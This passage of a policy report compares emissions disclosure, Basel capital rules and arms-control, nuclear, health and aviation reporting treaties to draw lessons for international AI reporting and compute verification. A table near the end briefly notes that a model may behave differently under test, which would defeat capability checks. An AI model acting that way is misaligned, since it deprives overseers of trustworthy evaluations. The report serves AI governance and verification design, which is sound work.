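Two later studies also found reductions of about 8 percent. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) estimated that emissions from industrial facilities under the American programme fell by 7.9 percent after the figures became public. Its evidence suggests that managers used the data to compare their plants with competitors' and feared that legislation would follow. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) studied a British rule that made listed companies publish emissions in their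 annual reports. These companies cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar European firms, with no significant loss of profit margin.

Much of the British data was already public under the EU's carbon market, but it was spread across individual sites. Putting a total in the annual report made it easier to see how a company was doing. This supports using a common format for AI disclosures, and Tomar's findings support the claim that companies can improve when they see what their rivals report. However, a plant manager who learns that a competitor emits less may also find a way to save fuel, while an AI company that matches a competitor's longer testing faces a delay.

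### Why banks have a common floor

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and financial regulators, agreed its first common capital rules in 1988. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The agreement required international banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to an ordinary company required $8 of capital, while a $100 loan secured on a home required $4. Banks' reports showed whether they met this minimum safety standard.

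The committee wanted to make banks safer and competition between them fairer. Capital is usually more expensive for a bank than borrowed money, so a bank whose government lets it hold less can offer cheaper loans. Japanese banks had used low funding costs to win more than a third of international lending. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, concluded that the rules did not remove their advantage. His study of share prices in seven countries found that Japanese bank shareholders gained about 32 percent around 19 announcements connected with the agreement. Share prices reflect what investors expected, so they are indirect evidence of how competition changed.

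Differences in national rules continued to influence where banks lent. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied lending from 26 countries to about 120 others and found that banks moved funds towards countries with fewer regulations. The effect was stronger when the receiving country protected property and creditors well, which suggests that banks wanted lighter rules but still valued legal protection. The study compares countries that differ in many ways, so it is better evidence of a pattern than of how much money a particular rule would move.

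British data give a clearer estimate of how much lending shifts to banks that a rule doesn't cover. Between 1998 and 2007, regulators in the United Kingdom set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised, but local branches of foreign banks answered to regulators in their home countries. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared the two groups. When requirements rose, the supervised banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of the initial reduction. The main difficulty with this estimate is that regulators may have raised requirements for banks that were already in trouble and would have lent less anyway.

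A later version of the Basel rules partly closes this gap. When a country raises a particular safety buffer during a credit boom, other members must apply it to their own banks' lending there, up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Foreign banks then lose much of their advantage while staying under their home regulators. Governments could similarly require their own AI developers to meet another country's safety rule when they sell there, which would help a country too small to enforce the rule alone.

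Banks that must meet the same minimum capital ratio can still disagree about how much risk they are taking. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. In extreme cases, the differences in their answers were enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from a 10 percent benchmark to as low as 8 percent or as high as 12 percent. Most banks' answers were closer together, and some of the differences were honest disagreements about rare losses.

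Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found from German loan records that banks systematically underreported risk under rules that let them calculate it with their own models. Banks with more to gain from underreporting did so more. The reports looked more precise than those under the older, simpler rules but were less reliable. A general economic trend is an unlikely explanation because the study compared these loans with loans under the older rules, though the result comes from one country's banks.

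### How far these results apply to AI

Regulators have far fewer companies to supervise in frontier AI than in banking or tax. Thousands of small institutions report under the Common Reporting Standard, and some are owned by the people they report on. A regulator could follow every leading AI developer closely and would notice if one stopped reporting. But with so few companies, one company's unusual year could change the average, so researchers may never be able to measure the effects of an AI law as precisely as those of a rule covering thousands of industrial plants.

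Some coverage gaps are also easier to close in AI because companies sell across borders. A depositor can escape a Swiss rule by moving money to Miami, but a developer that moves its headquarters must still follow the EU's rules if it sells in the EU. The protection is weaker for work that never reaches a customer, because a company could train or test a dangerous model in a country with few rules, much as owners shifted emissions to plants outside the American programme.

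The tax and pollution results rely on quantities that are hard to dispute. A bank balance is a sum of money, and an engineer can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. There is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Bank risk is a closer parallel. Even with decades of data on defaults, banks assessed identical loans differently and had reasons to choose the lower risk estimate. AI regulators should expect more disagreement, and a common reporting form would not resolve it.

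Secrecy also weakens the parallel with pollution reporting, where publication itself seems to have put pressure on companies. The most sensitive AI reports could help attackers, so they would have to go confidentially to governments, as tax reports do. Parrinello points out that only the two countries involved can observe an exchange of tax information, which makes it hard to tell whether it is working. Worldwide deposit figures from Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that such reports have less effect when the receiving authority is poorly equipped to use them.

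AI differs from these fields most in its military value. In 2009, under threat of sanctions, every tax haven promised within five days to sign treaties, but the havens were mostly small and had only banking business to lose. No group of countries has similar power over the United States or China. The United States has stayed outside the Common Reporting Standard even though mainly money was at stake, and either government would probably give up much more before it let a rival see the capabilities of models it considers important to its defence.

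## Treaties that require states to report to one another

Rival states have exchanged reports on militarily sensitive subjects for decades. They have also promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes. The quality of these reports has varied widely.

| Arrangement | Duty | Participation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants | About 60% of members in 2024 | Nobody |
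| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Declare weapons and relevant chemical plants | 193 members, eight of which declared stockpiles | International inspectors |
| **New START** | Twice-yearly data and frequent notices on nuclear forces | Both parties until 2023 | Each other's inspectors and satellites |
| **Vienna Document** | Yearly data on armed forces, notice of large exercises | At least 4 of 57 states gave no data for 2024 | Visiting officers from other states |
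| **Nuclear Early Notification Convention** | Immediate notice of accidents that may spread radiation abroad | Too few accidents to give a rate | Foreign radiation monitors |
| **International Health Regulations** | Assess an outbreak within 48 hours, notify within 24 more | Unknown, as nobody can count hidden outbreaks | World Health Organization (WHO), using outside sources |
| **Aviation's Annex 13** | Investigate crashes and publish the findings | Little more than half of recent final reports published | Investigators from other states involved |

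### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing or possessing biological weapons. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports to reduce suspicion. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) notes that, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the convention has no international organisation to implement it. A support unit of about four people collects the reports.

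Members submitted a record 113 reports in 2024. The unit's chief told delegates that the number of members that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025 (United Nations, 2025). But only 67 countries met the 2025 deadline, and about 65 percent of that year's reports were open only to other governments.

Those governments seldom read one another's reports. When the unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for the convention in their countries, 59 percent said they never or hardly ever looked at them, and only 7 percent said they looked regularly. The chief also reminded delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

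Some delegations want to make reports under the biological convention compulsory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). The Arms Trade Treaty suggests that a legal duty might not be enough to make states report. It requires yearly reports on arms imports and exports, but almost three months after the deadline, only 61 percent of the reports for 2025 had been submitted, according to Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026). The rate is about the same under the biological convention, whose members still disagree about whether they have to report. Bhutan argued that smaller states mainly lack staff and money, which a legal duty would not give them.

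The convention's worst failure began before the yearly reports existed. Britain's draft treaty included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

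The United States publicly ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile, but the Soviet Union did not follow. American agencies had used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the US programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concludes that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision. Still, a government that gives up a weapon but lets its rival believe otherwise loses any chance that the rival will copy its restraint.

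The United States suspected the Soviet programme by 1984, three years before the first yearly reports, which did not settle the matter. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain, and British and American leaders then raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times. President Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open military laboratories to visitors, but talks on access collapsed in 1996.

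Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Russian officials have since gone back to describing the Soviet programme as purely defensive. The U.S. State Department (2025) believes that Russia still has an offensive programme, and says that Russia's yearly reports have consistently declared "nothing new" about biodefence research and have never mentioned the military sites. This is a rival's assessment, and nobody can test it while the sites remain closed.

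Governments can disagree about whether a report exists. The State Department says that Iran reported twice between 2011 and 2024, but the support unit lists Iran among the countries that reported in at least three of the five years to 2025. One more report in 2025 would not explain the difference.

Negotiators tried to add legally binding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023. The group needs consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes objections from Iran and Russia, as well as American questions about making verification legally binding. After the August session, the group had five negotiating days left before its report was due, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

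### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections, which the biological treaty does not. Members declare any chemical weapons they have and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors to check the declarations on site. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling more than 70,000 tonnes, and by July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed that all of these stockpiles, including those of the United States and Russia, had been destroyed.

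This is the best example of rivals reporting truthfully about weapons and then giving them up. However, the convention required them to destroy the weapons, so the declarations alone don't explain why they did so. By the 1990s, both countries also had good reasons to get rid of ageing stockpiles that were dangerous to store.

Inspectors have had much more trouble with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. But President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Syria made real progress in cleaning up what remained of the programme only under a new government, after Assad's overthrow in December 2024.

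In September 2017, the OPCW also confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The United States blames Russia for that attack and the later poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and believes Russia has an undeclared programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

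Any member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of almost any site in that member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. An accusation that inspectors failed to confirm would embarrass the accuser, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. A similar right in an AI agreement might also go unused unless an independent body could start inspections on its own.

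### Nuclear forces and armies

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their forces. They also notified each other whenever they moved certain missiles or bombers. The Russian International Affairs Council puts the average at five or six notices a day.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. In one type, the inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to hide their design but had to leave the number visible. Both countries also had satellites that could count silos and submarines, so a false report carried a serious risk of discovery.

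Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine (PBS). The United States offered to continue exchanging data, but Russia refused, and in March the United States stopped as well (Fortune, 2023). The treaty expired in February 2026.

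The Russian International Affairs Council gives a more specific reason, saying the "final straw" was that Russia had to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with help from American intelligence. This is one side's account, but the problem it describes is plausible, because reports that reassure a rival in peacetime can also help it choose targets in a war.

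Although other reporting had stopped, the two governments agreed in June 2023 to continue notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Relations were equally bad in both cases, so hostility alone cannot explain why one kind of report continued and the other did not. A launch notice gives a rival very little information it could use in an attack, and it protects the sender from having a test mistaken for an attack.

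New START combined reports with limits on weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the reports alone eased the arms competition. Russia said it would still keep to the limits after it stopped reporting, which suggests it saw some value in restraint. But without data or inspections, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether Russia was complying.

The Vienna Document covers conventional forces in Europe and Central Asia. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange data on their armed forces every December and give notice of exercises above set sizes, such as 9,000 troops. The commitments are political rather than legally binding. Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan provided no data for 2024, according to the State Department. More than 90 percent of the 57 participating states may therefore have complied, but that rate is not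 very reassuring because Russia has the largest army in the region.

The document failed in early 2022, when Belarus did not properly notify other states of the Russian forces massing on its territory to attack Ukraine. When the Baltic states used a procedure for questioning unusual military activity, Belarus did not cooperate in good faith. Russia ignored a similar request from Ukraine. It later stopped supplying its yearly data. Russia argued that other countries had suspended their duties towards it, but it also withheld the data from countries that were still sending theirs.

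### Nuclear accidents

On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Within five months, governments had agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to immediately notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident could spread a significant amount of radiation across a border.

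Countries have good reason to report a large nuclear accident, since radiation monitors abroad would detect it anyway. They are less certain to report smaller releases. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has admitted to the release. The levels measured abroad were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report.

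Under the convention, states can choose whether to report nuclear weapons accidents. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations in the global network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. A country can therefore weaken outside detection if some of the detectors are on its territory.

### Disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak. It then has 24 hours to notify the WHO if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. Countries adopted these rules in 2005, after China concealed the SARS epidemic in 2002 and 2003.

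The revised rules also let the WHO act on information from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources, and ask the government concerned for an answer within 24 hours. This helped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, though not enough. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from the city's website and an online disease-alert service. They asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

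Prompt reporting can also harm the state that reports. In November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant soon after its scientists identified it. Within days, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that this amounted to punishing the country for its scientific skill. Under the regulations, such restrictions should be based on scientific evidence and go no further than necessary, but the WHO can't force governments to lift them.

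An AI developer or government could face the same problem. If the first country to report a dangerous model failure loses customers or faces export controls, others will learn to investigate less or report later.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and promised poorer countries more help with money and medical supplies. They did not create a penalty for governments that impose unjustified travel bans. The United States rejected the amendments. Governments are also negotiating separately over how to give countries that share dangerous pathogens some of the benefits, such as vaccines. The WHO reported that those talks were still under way in September 2026.

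### Air crashes

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation makes the country where an aircraft crashes responsible for the investigation. That country must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each can send an expert to take part. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and governments must protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from most other uses.

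This arrangement works even between rivals. When a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators helped recover data from its recorders. Both countries flew the same type of aircraft and would have wanted to know about a defect. But three years after the crash, China had not published a final report, and many other countries also publish late or not at all.

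Governments find it hardest to report candidly when they are themselves to blame. In January 2020, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. It denied this for three days, until videos and foreign intelligence made the denial impossible to sustain. It then led the investigation under Annex 13, even though its own armed forces were responsible. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, rejected the final report as inadequate. A similar rule for AI would let a government investigate an incident caused by its own intelligence agency.

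### What makes honest reporting more likely

The better-functioning arrangements have several features in common, but none of these features guarantees honesty.

A clear trigger makes it harder for governments looking for a loophole to excuse silence, but it does not help with those prepared to break the rule openly. The nuclear convention's phrase about "significance" for another state allowed Russia to say nothing about the ruthenium. A threshold set at a fixed concentration of radiation would not have. The Vienna Document has numerical thresholds, but Belarus and Russia disregarded them when they were preparing a war.

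The chance of discovery seems to matter more. The Soviet Union acknowledged Chernobyl within days because Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, while its biological programme remained officially secret for two decades. New START used both satellites and inspectors for verification, but this did not keep Russia in the treaty, and detecting the ruthenium did not lead to an admission. Outside detection limits what a government can hide, but other governments still have to decide how to respond to a denial.

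Protecting those who report should also help, as aviation tries to do by separating safety from blame. South Africa is an exception, because it reported Omicron quickly despite having little protection from travel bans. Its scientists worked openly with colleagues abroad, so the discovery would have been hard to suppress. A country with tighter control over its scientists might have chosen differently.

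Finally, countries report more willingly when they get something in return. Airlines everywhere benefit from learning why an aircraft crashed, and a country makes itself safer by giving notice of its missile launches. But the benefit has to outweigh the drawbacks even in a crisis. Russia benefited from American data under New START, yet gave up that data when the drawbacks of reporting grew.

All of these comparisons share a weakness. Governments choose which treaties to join and help write the rules, so countries that report honestly under a treaty may already have wanted to cooperate. The United States and Russia negotiated New START while relations were improving, and its data exchange ended when relations collapsed, so the treaty may have reflected their goodwill more than it created it.

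Changes within a single treaty are slightly better evidence because the members and the subject stay the same. The survival of launch notices after June 2023 is useful for this reason, but it is only one case and doesn't show how much any feature would improve reporting between the United States and China.

### What outsiders could check in AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways and biological weapons in others. Training a large model requires big, power-hungry buildings full of specialised chips, and such buildings are easier to find than a small laboratory. But the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or search for software flaws, just as a biology laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. After training, someone can copy the model onto a few portable drives.

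In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training could be about as manageable as verification has been in nuclear arms control. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets and setting up a basic inspection system before governments urgently need it.

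Large training runs are easier to monitor because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws, takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer would need roughly 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days, and hiding that many would be difficult. However, newer chips reduce the number needed, and a developer could spread the work across several sites or conceal it among ordinary business in a much larger data centre.

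Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors could check whether the declared training would have produced those snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. The method depends on trustworthy hardware, and a state would be reluctant to accept hardware from its rival.

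| What a government might declare | How outsiders could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size of data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales, visits | Small sites and chips rented abroad |
| Computation used to train a model | Chip records and repeated parts of the training | Tampered hardware and unrecorded chips |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Joint tests by several countries' institutes | The developer may supply a different version, or the model may behave differently under test |
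| An agent's break-in abroad | The victim's own system records | The victim may not notice |
| Safeguards during internal use | Inspectors stationed at the company | Access to trade and military secrets |
| New training methods | No reliable method | Researchers can keep them secret |

Outside tests of AI models could borrow from New START, under which inspectors could count warheads while they were covered. An inspector might similarly learn whether a model had passed an agreed test without seeing its weights or answers. However, a pass would be less conclusive than a correct warhead count, because a more skilled tester may find an ability that another missed.

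The table also omits whether a rival plans to speed up next year, which matters most for competitive pressure. Inspectors can find a new data centre under construction, but they can't observe a decision to spend less on safety.

The most promising first step for rivals is still to notify each other of AI accidents that cross a border, because these notices protect the sender from a misunderstanding, as missile launch notices do. Declarations about large data centres could follow, since satellites already reveal some of the same facts. Detailed reports on the capabilities of military models would be the hardest to sustain, for the same reason that Russia stopped reporting the locations of its bombers.
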